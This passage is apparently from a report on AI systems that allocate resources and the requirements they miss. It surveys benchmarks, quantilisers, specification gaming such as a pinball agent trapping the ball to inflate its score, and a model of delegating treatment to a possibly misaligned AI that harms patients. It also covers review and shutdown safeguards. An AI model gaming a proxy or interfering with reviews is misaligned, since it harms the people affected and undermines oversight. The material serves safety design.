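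Zhou and colleagues trained a separate checker on pairs of programs, one correct and one that ran but was wrong, and used it to guide a search for better programs. This raised accuracy on the industrial problems from 47.6% to 64.3% when GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, wrote the programs. However, they counted a program as correct if its objective value matched the known one, so the aircraft program would have passed even though half its constraints were missing.

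Some briefs are harder to translate than others. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OPT-Engine*, took standard problems and changed one thing at a time. One of these was the knapsack problem, in which the solver chooses the most valuable items whose total weight is at most C. They made three kinds of change:

1. They reworded the description in more complex language.
2. They added a constant to the objective, which changes the score but not the best choice.
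3. They added one or two simple constraints. For the knapsack, exactly one of items 1 and 2 had to go in, and choosing item 3 reduced the weight limit by 2 kg.

In symbols, the third change is

x₁ + x₂ = 1; Σ wᵢxᵢ ≤ C − 2x₃

where xᵢ is 1 if item i goes in and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is its weight. The new problem is no larger and hardly any more difficult for a solver. Yet the added constraints clearly lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3.2 on each type of problem, while harder wording and the added constant had almost no effect. The drop occurred both when the model reasoned in text and when it wrote code for a solver, and the errors included omitted constraints.

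Chen and colleagues suggest that language models rely on the textbook versions of these problems, which are common in their training data. If so, models are most likely to omit the rules that are unusual to a company. The experiment provides weaker evidence about objectives, because adding a constant is a very mild change. A brief with two competing aims could well be harder for a model to handle.

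### Stated constraints broken in the decision

An agent can also skip the model and decide directly. Tso, Schmittou and colleagues (2026), in *ConstraintBench*, gave six language models 200 fully specified problems from ten fields, including shift scheduling, order fulfilment and portfolio choice. Each model had one attempt and no solver. A program then checked every constraint and compared the plan with the best possible one. These are the results from February 2026:

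| Model | Met every constraint | Also within 0.1% of the best score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-pro | 65.0% | 30.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.0% | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.5% | 12.5% |
| o4-mini | 50.5% | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 44.5% | 8.5% |

Plans that met every constraint averaged 89% to 96% of the best value. The six models had more trouble finding such plans at all, especially where constraints interact. They met every constraint in 85.0% of attempts at choosing sites for facilities, 66.7% of attempts at portfolio choice, and one of 120 attempts at crew assignment, where rules on coverage, qualifications and balanced workloads all affect one another.

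A plan that breaks one rule gets the same score as a plan that breaks them all or an answer the scoring program can't read. Excluding Claude Opus 4.6's 13 unreadable or failed responses raises its pass rate from 49.0% to 52.4%.

Giving the search to a solver prevents many constraint violations. Chen and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on problems that ask for the cheapest way to move goods through a network. On the hardest ones, it met the constraints in none of its attempts when it reasoned in text, in 75% when it could run calculations in Python, and in 100% when it wrote code for a solver. With a solver, the rate was lower, at 88%, on the hardest route-planning problems. A solver can't correct mistakes the model makes when turning the brief into code, so a separate program should still check the final allocation against the original brief.

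A model may follow a rule at the start of a session and break it later. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested this with a software-debugging task. Near the start, the model read eight formatting rules. Three required something, such as including an incident number in every response, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. Ordinary requests followed, and descriptions of 20 extra tools added about 10,000 tokens (short pieces of text) for the model to process. Gamage then asked for a detailed report and checked it against the rules.

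In trials in March and April 2026, the share of Mistral Large 3's reports that obeyed a ban on bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, though every report still included the required incident number. Nemotron Super 120B and Qwen 3.5 397B also broke prohibitions significantly more often than requirements, but Gemma 4 31B followed nearly all the rules throughout.

A prohibition is easier to break by accident than a requirement, because a single bullet point anywhere breaks the ban on them, while the incident number has to appear only once. That could explain why models break prohibitions more often, but not why they break them more as the session goes on, unless the reports also get longer. The rules were also arbitrary, and a model might take "never buy from a sanctioned supplier" more seriously than a ban on bullet points. Gamage acknowledges that this is untested.

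Many allocation rules are prohibitions, including every cap in the grain purchase. A purchasing agent could stop following the port limit but still add the right reference number to each order, and a monitor that checked only for the number would not detect the violation. Gamage reports that repeating the rules during the session restores compliance.

Models do much better with a few simple numerical limits. In *OpenPM*, Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked five models to build portfolios of large American companies' shares, with at most 10% in any company and at most 20 companies. The models were GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.7 from Anthropic, and Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3.2 from Chinese developers. Each made 18 proposals, all for the same trading date. None of the 90 proposals broke either limit, even before a separate program corrected them. In 24 of them the largest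 holding was exactly 10%, so a language model, like a solver, may treat a cap as an amount to use in full.

The correcting program also enforced a limit that the models couldn't see directly, a cap on each holding based on how easily the shares trade. To meet this cap, the program had to cut holdings in 37 of the 90 proposals, including 33 of the 36 from Qwen3-Max and GPT-4o mini. It cut holdings in only 4 of the 54 proposals from the other three models.

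This doesn't prove that the other three inferred the limit. When choosing from 50 candidates, GPT-4o mini held about 10 companies on average and Qwen3-Max about 11, while the others held roughly 15 to 20. With a 10% cap, a portfolio needs at least ten companies to invest all the money. Smaller holdings are less likely to exceed a hidden cap, so spreading the money more widely may have kept the others' portfolios within a limit the models didn't know about.

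### Requirements the model has to infer

The benchmark *Implicit Intelligence* directly tests whether agents infer unstated constraints, using 205 scenarios on a simulated iPhone. In one, the user asks the agent to connect a colleague's AirPods so the two of them can listen to a podcast with one earbud each. Besides connecting the AirPods, the agent must send the full sound to both ears and centre the balance, which is set far to one side. It must then restart the podcast, because changing the sound setting pauses it. The agent can discover all this by checking the settings, but it can't ask the user anything.

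In February 2026, the best model was GPT-5.2-pro, which met every criterion in 48.3% of scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 39.5% and Gemini 3 Pro in 38.5%. On average, GPT-5.2-pro met 72.7% of the criteria in each scenario.

These figures don't measure how often models fail on ordinary requests, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter revised draft scenarios to make models fail. They then kept a scenario only if at least one leading model scored 70% or less and at least one met every criterion. This removed scenarios that every model passed, which raises failure rates. Suppose a model fails 100 of 1,000 ordinary requests, and every model passes 800 of them. Discarding those 800 raises the model's failure rate from 10% to 50%, because it still fails 100 of the remaining 200. The selection also removed scenarios that no model passed, which makes the remaining set easier.

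Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 partial failures in which the agent could have found the information it needed. Agents often acted without first looking for relevant information. They also turned on a feature but missed the settings it depends on, or changed something without checking whether the change should be temporary. A purchasing agent would make the first mistake if it compared the four grain prices without opening the shipping records that show A and B using the same port.

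**Investment advice.** A model can also have a relevant fact in front of it and hardly use it. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, described 1,000 invented clients to four OpenAI models and asked for a portfolio for each, chosen from 20 products. They measured diversification with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index and personalisation by comparing every pair of clients. If pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of product i in two clients' portfolios, their similarity is

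Σ min(pᵢ, qᵢ) / Σ max(pᵢ, qᵢ)

This equals 1 for identical portfolios and 0 for portfolios with nothing in common. If one client has 60% in shares and 40% in bonds and another has the reverse, the similarity is 0.8/1.2, or 0.67. The results, published in April 2026, were:

| Model | Concentration | Concentration with web search | Similarity | Similarity with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
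| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.43 |

Ross and Lo define the concentration index over asset classes and report seven classes. An index over seven classes can't fall below 1/7, or about 0.14, but one of the figures is 0.13, so the figures are probably for the 20 products. If so, an index of 0.19 is equivalent to about five equal holdings, and 0.13 to about eight.

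Web search made each portfolio more diverse, but it made the GPT-5.4 models' portfolios more similar to one another. If one adviser serves thousands of clients, each client may look well protected while all of them depend on the same products. Dairy farmers created the same problem when each chose the best bull. A buyer who wants diversity across recipients has to compare what different recipients receive.

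Ross and Lo also fitted statistical models to find which client facts predicted the advice. For most of the language models, the client's stated risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the predictive weight, and income for very little. GPT-5.4's advice depended on a more even mix of facts. Rules on suitable advice require an adviser to consider the client's whole situation, and the other facts were available to the models even without an explicit instruction to consider them. The study shows that the models were insensitive to most of these facts, but it doesn't establish that any particular recommendation was wrong, because advisers disagree about the right portfolio for any given client.

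*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) found a more extreme version of this in older models. In one experiment, 289 people and several language models chose between pairs of hypothetical patients who needed the same kidney. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. People generally gave age more weight than drinking, but could still prefer an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had a history of cancer. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 chose the younger patient regardless of drinking or cancer history, while Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker.

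In another experiment, the choices included flipping a coin. People chose this fairly often, but the models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more than the other models, though much less than people. Replacing the coin with "I need more information" didn't change the general pattern. A system that almost never says it needs more information will probably fill gaps with assumptions it doesn't state.

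The human choices are not a standard for hospitals to copy. Fetzer (2026) notes in the Penn State article *Who gets the kidney?* that the participants had no specified medical training. Consistency can also be a virtue in an allocation system, because similar patients should get similar treatment. The models are open to objection because they consistently ignored facts that most people thought relevant.

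A model trained to hesitate more often can still hesitate in the wrong cases. Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller models on 3,960 human choices, and the models began flipping a coin instead of always choosing. But over 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed over 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. A buyer should therefore check whether a system's questions concern real gaps, not just how many it asks.

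### A constraint-removal test

Buyers can test the system they plan to use on their own kind of problem by starting from a complete brief, removing one known constraint at a time, and seeing how the system responds. This shows which requirements the system misses, whereas OR-Clarify hides about half the relevant facts at once.

1. Write a complete brief and solve it with a trusted model to get the correct allocation.
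2. Run the system on the complete brief. Use a separate program to check every constraint, and count any unnecessary questions. This tests translation and compliance.
3. Remove one constraint and solve the trusted model again. If the allocation doesn't change, choose another constraint, because a system that missed this one would look right anyway. Removing D's cap from the grain brief fails this check.
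4. Give the shortened brief to the system in a new session, with the records and tools it would normally have.
5. Record whether it asks, infers, flags or stays silent.
6. Put the constraint back and repeat with the next one.

The four outcomes need clear definitions:

- **Asks:** the system puts a specific question about the missing requirement before it orders anything. A general invitation to add more doesn't count.
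- **Infers:** it applies the requirement without asking and says that it has done so.
- **Flags:** it names the gap in its answer but leaves the buyer to fill it.
- **Stays silent:** it does none of these. An order that happens to meet the requirement still belongs here if the system gives no explanation, since the buyer can't distinguish good judgment from luck.

For the grain purchase, the trusted model gives these results:

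| Removed from the brief | Order if the system stays silent | Cost | Chance of under 500 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 400 A, 400 C, 200 D | $210,000 | 1.1% |
| Port limit | 400 A, 400 B, 200 C | $204,000 | 4.7% |
| Supplier limits | 400 A, 600 C | $206,000 | 5.0% |
| Total of 1,000 tonnes | Nothing, or a made-up amount | $0 or unknown | 100% or unknown |

Both of the middle orders look like savings, so a buyer who judged the system by its bills would prefer it to stay silent.

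The test of the port limit should have two versions. In the first, the buyer removes the limit but leaves the shipping records, so a system that reads them carefully can infer the risk. In the second, the buyer also removes the records. The system then can't know about the port, and the best it can do is ask whether any suppliers share a route. A system that passes only the first version needs good data about suppliers. If it passes only the second, it may be asking from a checklist without reading the files.

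Language models can answer the same request differently each time, so one run per constraint is not enough. If the system mentions a missing constraint in all 20 runs, it could still fail to mention it up to 14% of the time, at 95% confidence. With 60 such runs, that upper limit falls to about 5%. The buyer should use most of the runs to test the omissions that would do the most harm. For example, if receiving under 500 tonnes costs $500,000, leaving out the port limit costs an average of about $12,000 per order, net of the $6,000 saving.

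Some runs should start late in a long session, after the agent has handled other orders, because agents in Gamage's tests followed prohibitions less reliably over time. Other runs should vary the wording and numbers so that a supplier can't tune the system to one published brief. Like OR-Clarify, the test covers only requirements that somebody has already thought of.

A passing result applies only to the model version tested. On *Implicit Intelligence*, GPT-5 passed 44.9% of scenarios, GPT-5.1 passed 20.5%, and GPT-5.2 passed 33.7%. If a supplier replaces the underlying model, the buyer should rerun the whole test before letting the new version place an order.

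## Limiting the harm from requirements nobody found

Some requirements stay unknown until an allocation breaks one, however carefully people look. Even without knowing what the objective lacks, an organisation can limit the damage by restricting how much a system changes, and how quickly.

### Holding omitted attributes fixed

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who proved that an optimiser can drive omitted attributes to their floors, also looked for ways to prevent it. Proposition 2 concerns a system that can leave every omitted attribute exactly where it started. Write x for the attributes in the proxy, z for the omitted ones and z⁰ for their starting levels. The principal then uses the proxy

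P(x) = U(x, z⁰)

While the omitted attributes stay at z⁰, the proxy equals the true value, so any gain in one is a gain in the other.

The recommender system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 3 each, for a total of 8. Unrestricted optimisation of revenue and engagement gives a total of 14.1. If diversity and well-being have to stay at 3, revenue and engagement can still rise to 6.4 each, for a total of 18.8 out of a possible 20. But if diversity and well-being start at 7 each, the same rule allows no improvement, because the system already uses all the available resource and revenue can rise only if something else falls.

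Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that it is hard to make a system avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. For example, a grain buyer who has never heard of the shared port can't tell a solver to keep 500 tonnes away from it. Freezing the whole order would keep the grain away, but would leave the solver nothing to optimize.

### Updating the objective in small steps

The other remedy lets the omitted attributes change, but the principal reviews the result at regular intervals and can change the proxy or switch the system off. In the worst case, however, the system destroys a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before the first review, so the only sure way to avoid a loss is to switch it off immediately (Proposition 3). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the system is efficient, meaning that it reduces an omitted attribute only to free resources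 for the proxy.

If the proxy has room for J attributes, the principal then picks the J with the highest sensitivities and values the rest at their current levels. Sensitivity, as before, is the value of spending one more unit of resource on an attribute, so every small trade now moves resources to where they are worth more. Theorem 3 guarantees that an increase in this proxy raises the true value, but only near the starting state, because sensitivities change as resources move.

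Proposition 4 extends this to repeated steps. Every step is an improvement if the system moves slowly enough to stay within the safe neighbourhood until the next review and the principal chooses the attributes afresh each time. The guarantee ends when the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive.

In the recommender, an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). When revenue and engagement are at 1 and the other two attributes are at 7, the sensitivities are 0.5 and 0.07 respectively, so revenue and engagement belong in the proxy until all four attributes reach 5. A designer who reviews the system then can stop it at the highest possible total. If it continues until revenue and engagement reach 7, the total loses everything it gained.

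Proposition 5 combines the two remedies. At each review, the principal puts only the most and least sensitive attributes into the proxy and holds the others fixed. Starting from 1, 1, 7 and 7, the system might first balance revenue against diversity, which brings both to 5 and the total to 18. Balancing engagement against well-being then brings the total to 20. Under the paper's assumptions, including diminishing returns, this process always converges to an optimal state. However, it requires a system that is efficient and can hold attributes fixed.

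Above all, somebody must be able to observe the attributes left out of the proxy and judge how much each one currently matters. People can do this for requirements they recognise but can't put into a formula, such as whether a meal is pleasant to eat, but not for the port, which has no effect on deliveries until the month it closes. The principal must also be able to change the objective or stop the system at every review, so the system must not be able to interfere with the reviews.

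Small steps are also safe only if harm builds up gradually. Suppose the buyer orders 500 tonnes each from A and C for a mill that can't run on less than 500. Moving one tonne from C to A saves $10 but raises the chance of a shortage from 0.4% to 8.8%, because C's 499 tonnes would no longer be enough if A failed to deliver. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model excludes such cases by assuming that the true value changes smoothly.

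### Quantilisers

A quantiliser limits optimisation without requiring anyone to know which requirements are missing. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose *New paper* (2015) summarises the idea. The quantiliser needs a trusted distribution of plans, such as the orders an experienced buyer might place. It ranks these plans by the written objective and picks one at random from the best fraction q, with common plans more likely than rare ones. If q is 1, it imitates the buyer. As q approaches 0, it becomes an optimiser restricted to plans the buyer might have chosen.

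The bound on hidden costs takes three steps.

1. Let D(a) be the probability of plan a under the trusted distribution, and Q(a) its probability under the quantiliser. Plans outside the best fraction have Q(a) = 0. Plans inside it keep their relative frequencies, scaled up by 1/q so that they add up to 1. A plan on the boundary may get less. So Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every plan.
2. Let c(a) ≥ 0 be the hidden cost of plan a. Then Q(a)c(a) ≤ D(a)c(a)/q.
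3. Adding this up over all plans shows that the quantiliser's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution.

The proof makes no use of what c measures, so the bound covers requirements that nobody has thought of.

Suppose one in 200 of the buyer's usual orders has a hidden flaw that costs $100,000, so the expected hidden cost is $500 an order. With q = 0.1, the quantiliser's expected hidden cost is at most $5,000 an order. It reaches that figure only if every flawed order is among the cheapest tenth, which would make one in 20 of those orders flawed. An optimiser could pick a flawed order every time, at a hidden cost of $100,000 each.

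The bound is useful only if flawed orders are rare in the trusted distribution. If one in ten of the usual orders were flawed, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 could pick a flawed order every time without violating the bound. *When to use quantilization* bases trust in a demonstrator on the intuition that a teacher may forget to mention some possible failures but should remember to mention mistakes they often make themselves. That reasoning fails for a mistake everyone makes without noticing, such as sending most of the grain through one port.

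Several decisions together can also do much more harm than the bound for a single decision suggests. Suppose a town has two mills and runs out of flour only if both place orders that depend on the port in the same month. If each mill's buyer independently places such an order in 5% of months, both do so in 0.25% of months. Two quantilisers with q = 0.1 could each place such orders ten times as often, in 50% of months, so both would do so in 25% of months, a 100-fold increase. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions, but it assumes that costs are independent, which rules out this kind of interaction.

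The derivation also assumes that hidden effects are never good. Suppose 90% of the usual orders bring an uncounted benefit of $1,000 and 10% an uncounted loss of $9,000. The hidden effects average zero, so the usual orders look harmless, but a quantiliser with q = 0.1 might choose only from the losing 10%. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that quantilising gives the best guarantee when hidden gains have a known upper limit. If hidden losses are limited but gains are not, either plain optimisation or plain imitation has a better guarantee. If neither is limited, only imitation has any guarantee.

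Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated control tasks and games with flawed proxies. In a pinball game, for example, a player could inflate the score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilisers did better than an optimiser on the true objective in all three tasks. They did clearly better than plain imitation on one task, with q at 0.01, and somewhat worse on the other two, including pinball, the only task for which the theory offered a guarantee. The quantilisers had learned from a limited number of demonstrations, so they only approximated the method in the proof.

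Related methods penalise a system for departing from its original behaviour, or stop its training early. Marklund and colleagues recommend such limits but note that they also reduce the value a system can produce, and Cross and colleagues suggest quantilisers for the same purpose. Staying close to the original behaviour doesn't help if the proxy is badly wrong about similar behaviour. In a small numerical example from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), the original behaviour has a true score of 0.31. A method with limited freedom to depart from it raises the true score to 0.60 when the proxy overrates rare outputs, but lowers it to 0.04, with a proxy score of 0.87, when the proxy overrates something within easy reach.

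A purchasing team could approximate a quantiliser by having experienced staff draft 100 acceptable orders and choosing one at random from the ten cheapest. For grants or medical care, a random choice may be harder to justify to the people who lose out.

### Delegating treatment to an AI of unknown alignment

Economists have studied a similar problem in which the designer doesn't know whether the AI shares the designer's aims. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) consider a hospital that lets an AI choose which patients get a risky treatment. Treating a patient scores +1 if it helps and −1 if it harms, and not treating scores 0. The hospital knows what share of each age group would benefit, but not which patients. An aligned AI picks the patients who would benefit, and a misaligned one does as much harm as it can. Fudenberg and Liang examine two safeguards: fixing the share of each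 group that the AI may treat, and restricting the information it sees.

Suppose the AI must treat exactly the share p. Their formulas then give these net benefits per 100 patients for the age groups in their example:

| Age group | Share who would benefit | Ignore the AI | Aligned AI | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 52% | 4 | 52 | −44 |
| 40–75 | 70% | 40 | 70 | 10 |
| Over 75 | 10% | 0 | 10 | −10 |

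Without the AI, the hospital would treat everyone in the first two groups and nobody in the third. In the three rows, the most it can gain from delegating is 48, 30 and 10, and the most it can lose is the same. The maximum gain and loss are equal whenever the AI's information might predict outcomes perfectly. A designer should then delegate in every group if they give the best case more weight than the worst, and in none if they give it less.

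The fixed treatment rate matters most for the oldest patients. Without it, a misaligned AI could treat all 90 of the patients in this group whom the treatment would harm, and the result would be −90 instead of −10. The hospital can enforce the rate just by counting the patients treated, even if it doesn't know how the AI chooses them.

Restricting the inputs can improve the trade-off. Suppose the hospital gives the AI only information that can't lower an older patient's estimated chance of benefit below 5% but can raise it as high as 100%. The best policy then lets the AI treat about 5.3% of the group, which is (0.10 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.05). The hospital's maximum gain falls from 10 to 5.3 per 100 patients, and its maximum loss falls slightly more, from 10 to 4.7. With the best choice of inputs, a hospital that becomes more cautious should stop relying on the AI first for the over-75s, then for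 those aged 40 to 75, and last for the youngest group. The order depends on how far each group's share is from 50%, where treating and not treating are equally good.

In practice, a hospital would struggle to find information with such exact limits on what it can reveal. The last column is also too pessimistic for most allocation systems, because an incomplete objective isn't adversarial. Fudenberg and Liang leave two cases for future work, partly aligned AI and a hospital that learns from results over time.

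### Limits on change and staged release

The theory suggests several rules that a buyer could write into a deployment plan:

| Safeguard | Example for the grain purchase | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on change | Move at most 100 tonnes between suppliers from one order to the next | Thresholds; slow drift |
| Staged release | Use the program at one warehouse in ten for six months | Rare events; effects that appear only at full scale |
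| Human approval | A manager signs any order that gives one supplier over half | Flaws the manager can't see |
| Reversible commitment | Sign monthly contracts instead of annual ones | Harm done before the next order |
| Monitoring with a trigger | Go back to the old order if late deliveries double | Quantities nobody tracks |

A limit on change replaces the instruction to hold every unknown attribute still. If x⁰ᵢ is the current order from supplier i, the constraint for the 100-tonne limit is

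Σ |xᵢ − x⁰ᵢ| ≤ 200

The right side is 200 because each tonne that moves counts once where it leaves and once where it arrives. A linear solver can handle this rule with a few extra variables. But if x⁰ is always the previous order, the solver can turn an even split between A and C into an all-A order in five months. The buyer should also limit the total change from a fixed reference order until somebody has reviewed it.

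NHS England (2025) sets a target share of funding for each area but limits how quickly areas move towards it, to avoid destabilising local health services. In 2025/26, the adjustment was at most 0.5% for areas more than 2.5% away from their target, according to Carnall Farrar's *Revenue finance and contracting guidance for 2025 26* (2025). NHS England can apply this limit without listing everything that a sudden cut might damage.

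In a staged release, the program first makes recommendations that nobody carries out. It then controls a small part of the allocation, preferably chosen at random so that the comparison with the rest is fair. Each stage, like the small steps in Proposition 4, should last long enough for problems to show before the next one starts.

A small trial can take far too long to reveal a rare problem. The buyer would need 74 monthly orders, or more than six years, to have a 95% chance of seeing the port close. Running the trial at 74 warehouses for a month wouldn't help if they all use the same port, because it would either close for all of them or for none. Small trials also miss harm that comes from many people making the same choice, as when the dairy farmers all used the same few bulls. Removing suppliers and routes in a simulation is a better way to look for both kinds of problem.

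### How monitoring exposed a fault in lung allocation

On 9 March 2023, the US Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) began ranking patients for donated lungs by a single score that combines all the factors in a match. OPTN (2023) found that transplants rose by 11.2% in the first six months, from 1,387 to 1,543, compared with the six months before. The number of patients removed from the waiting list because they had died or become too sick for a transplant fell from 111 to 82.

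Patients with blood type O did worse. OPTN's *Early Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants* reports that their transplants fell from 308 to 276. These patients can accept lungs only from type O donors, while patients with other blood types can often use type O lungs too, so an allocation system has to account for their smaller supply. The simulation used to develop the new policy did not predict the drop because it left out screening for incompatible blood types. The live system screened correctly, as OPTN's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase* explains, so the constraint was missing only from the simulation.

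OPTN told Medical Xpress (2024) that it had detected the problem through routine monitoring. UNOS, the organisation that ran the system, describes a two-week public consultation, after which a corrected score took effect on 27 September. Type O transplant rates then rose, and overall waiting-list mortality was lower than before the new system, according to OPTN's *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous distribution policy*. But the correction came more than six months after the launch, and type O patients had found it harder to get lungs in the meantime.

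OPTN's *Lung Transplants Continue to Increase Six Months Post-Implementation of New Lung Policy* reports that type O transplants fell from 646 to 601 over six months. If the counts vary at random, that fall is about 1.3 standard deviations and could easily be chance. But total transplants were rising, so type O's share fell from about 47% to 39%, a drop of about four standard errors. A monitoring trigger based on the share would have given a much clearer signal than one based on the count.

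An organisation can't monitor a requirement it doesn't know about, but it can monitor quantities that are likely to change when one is violated. These include each group's share, the largest single share, the number of people who get nothing, the number of complaints, and how often staff change the plan by hand. For each quantity, the organisation should decide before launch what change will lead it to stop the system, who has the authority to stop it, and which allocation will replace it. Otherwise, people will argue about whether a change matters while the system keeps running.

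Too many triggers cause false alarms. With 20 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm every month, at least one will go off in 64% of months. One solution is a mild trigger that pauses the next stage of the release and a stricter one that stops the system.

### Approval and reversible commitments

Human approval works best when a plan's effects, rather than its score, determine whether it needs review. A rule that sends only low-scoring plans to a manager could let the worst ones through, because the score doesn't account for missing requirements. It is better to review plans that make large changes, give one recipient a very large share, or can't be undone. The manager also needs the power to refuse a plan, which Australia's home-care assessors no longer have.

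Switching a system off stops further harm but doesn't undo harm already done. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the off signal holds the world in its current state. A grain buyer with monthly contracts can return to its old suppliers in a few weeks if they are still in business and have grain to sell. Keeping a small regular order with each of them makes that more likely. A hospital can't take back a transplanted liver, so it has much more reason to test its formula on past patients' records before using it.

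### What these safeguards cost

Safeguards that don't depend on knowing the missing requirement also block harmless improvements. Suppose a buyer has always ordered everything from D and could switch to C, which is just as reliable, doesn't use the port and saves $20,000 an order. If the buyer can shift only 100 tonnes a month, the switch takes ten orders and forgoes $90,000 in savings. That is reasonable if the switch might have an unknown cost of that size, but not if the buyer has dealt with C for years. Loosening the limits as evidence builds up reduces this loss.

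Limits on change also protect whatever is unfair in the current allocation. In the 2026/27 figures for primary medical care from NHS England (2025), the Humber and North Yorkshire area started 1.26%, or about £5 million, above its fair-share target. The year's adjustment reduced this only to 1.13%. At that pace, the area would take about ten years to reach its target, while areas below theirs wait for the money. Similarly, a one-hour limit on changes to Boston's school start times would have preserved much of the advantage that richer neighbourhoods already had. NHS England publishes each area's target and its distance from it, so people can argue for a faster pace because they can see how much unfairness the limit preserves, which would be hidden without a stated target.

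Managers can fall into approving plans without reading them. If one in 1,000 flagged plans is bad, a manager who approves them all unread will be right 99.9% of the time, so a high rate of correct decisions doesn't show that anyone is checking. The organisation can test this by occasionally inserting a plan with a known fault, such as an order that sends everything through the port, and recording how often the manager catches it. If the manager misses most of these faults, raising the threshold so that fewer plans need approval may help, since each plan can then get more attention.
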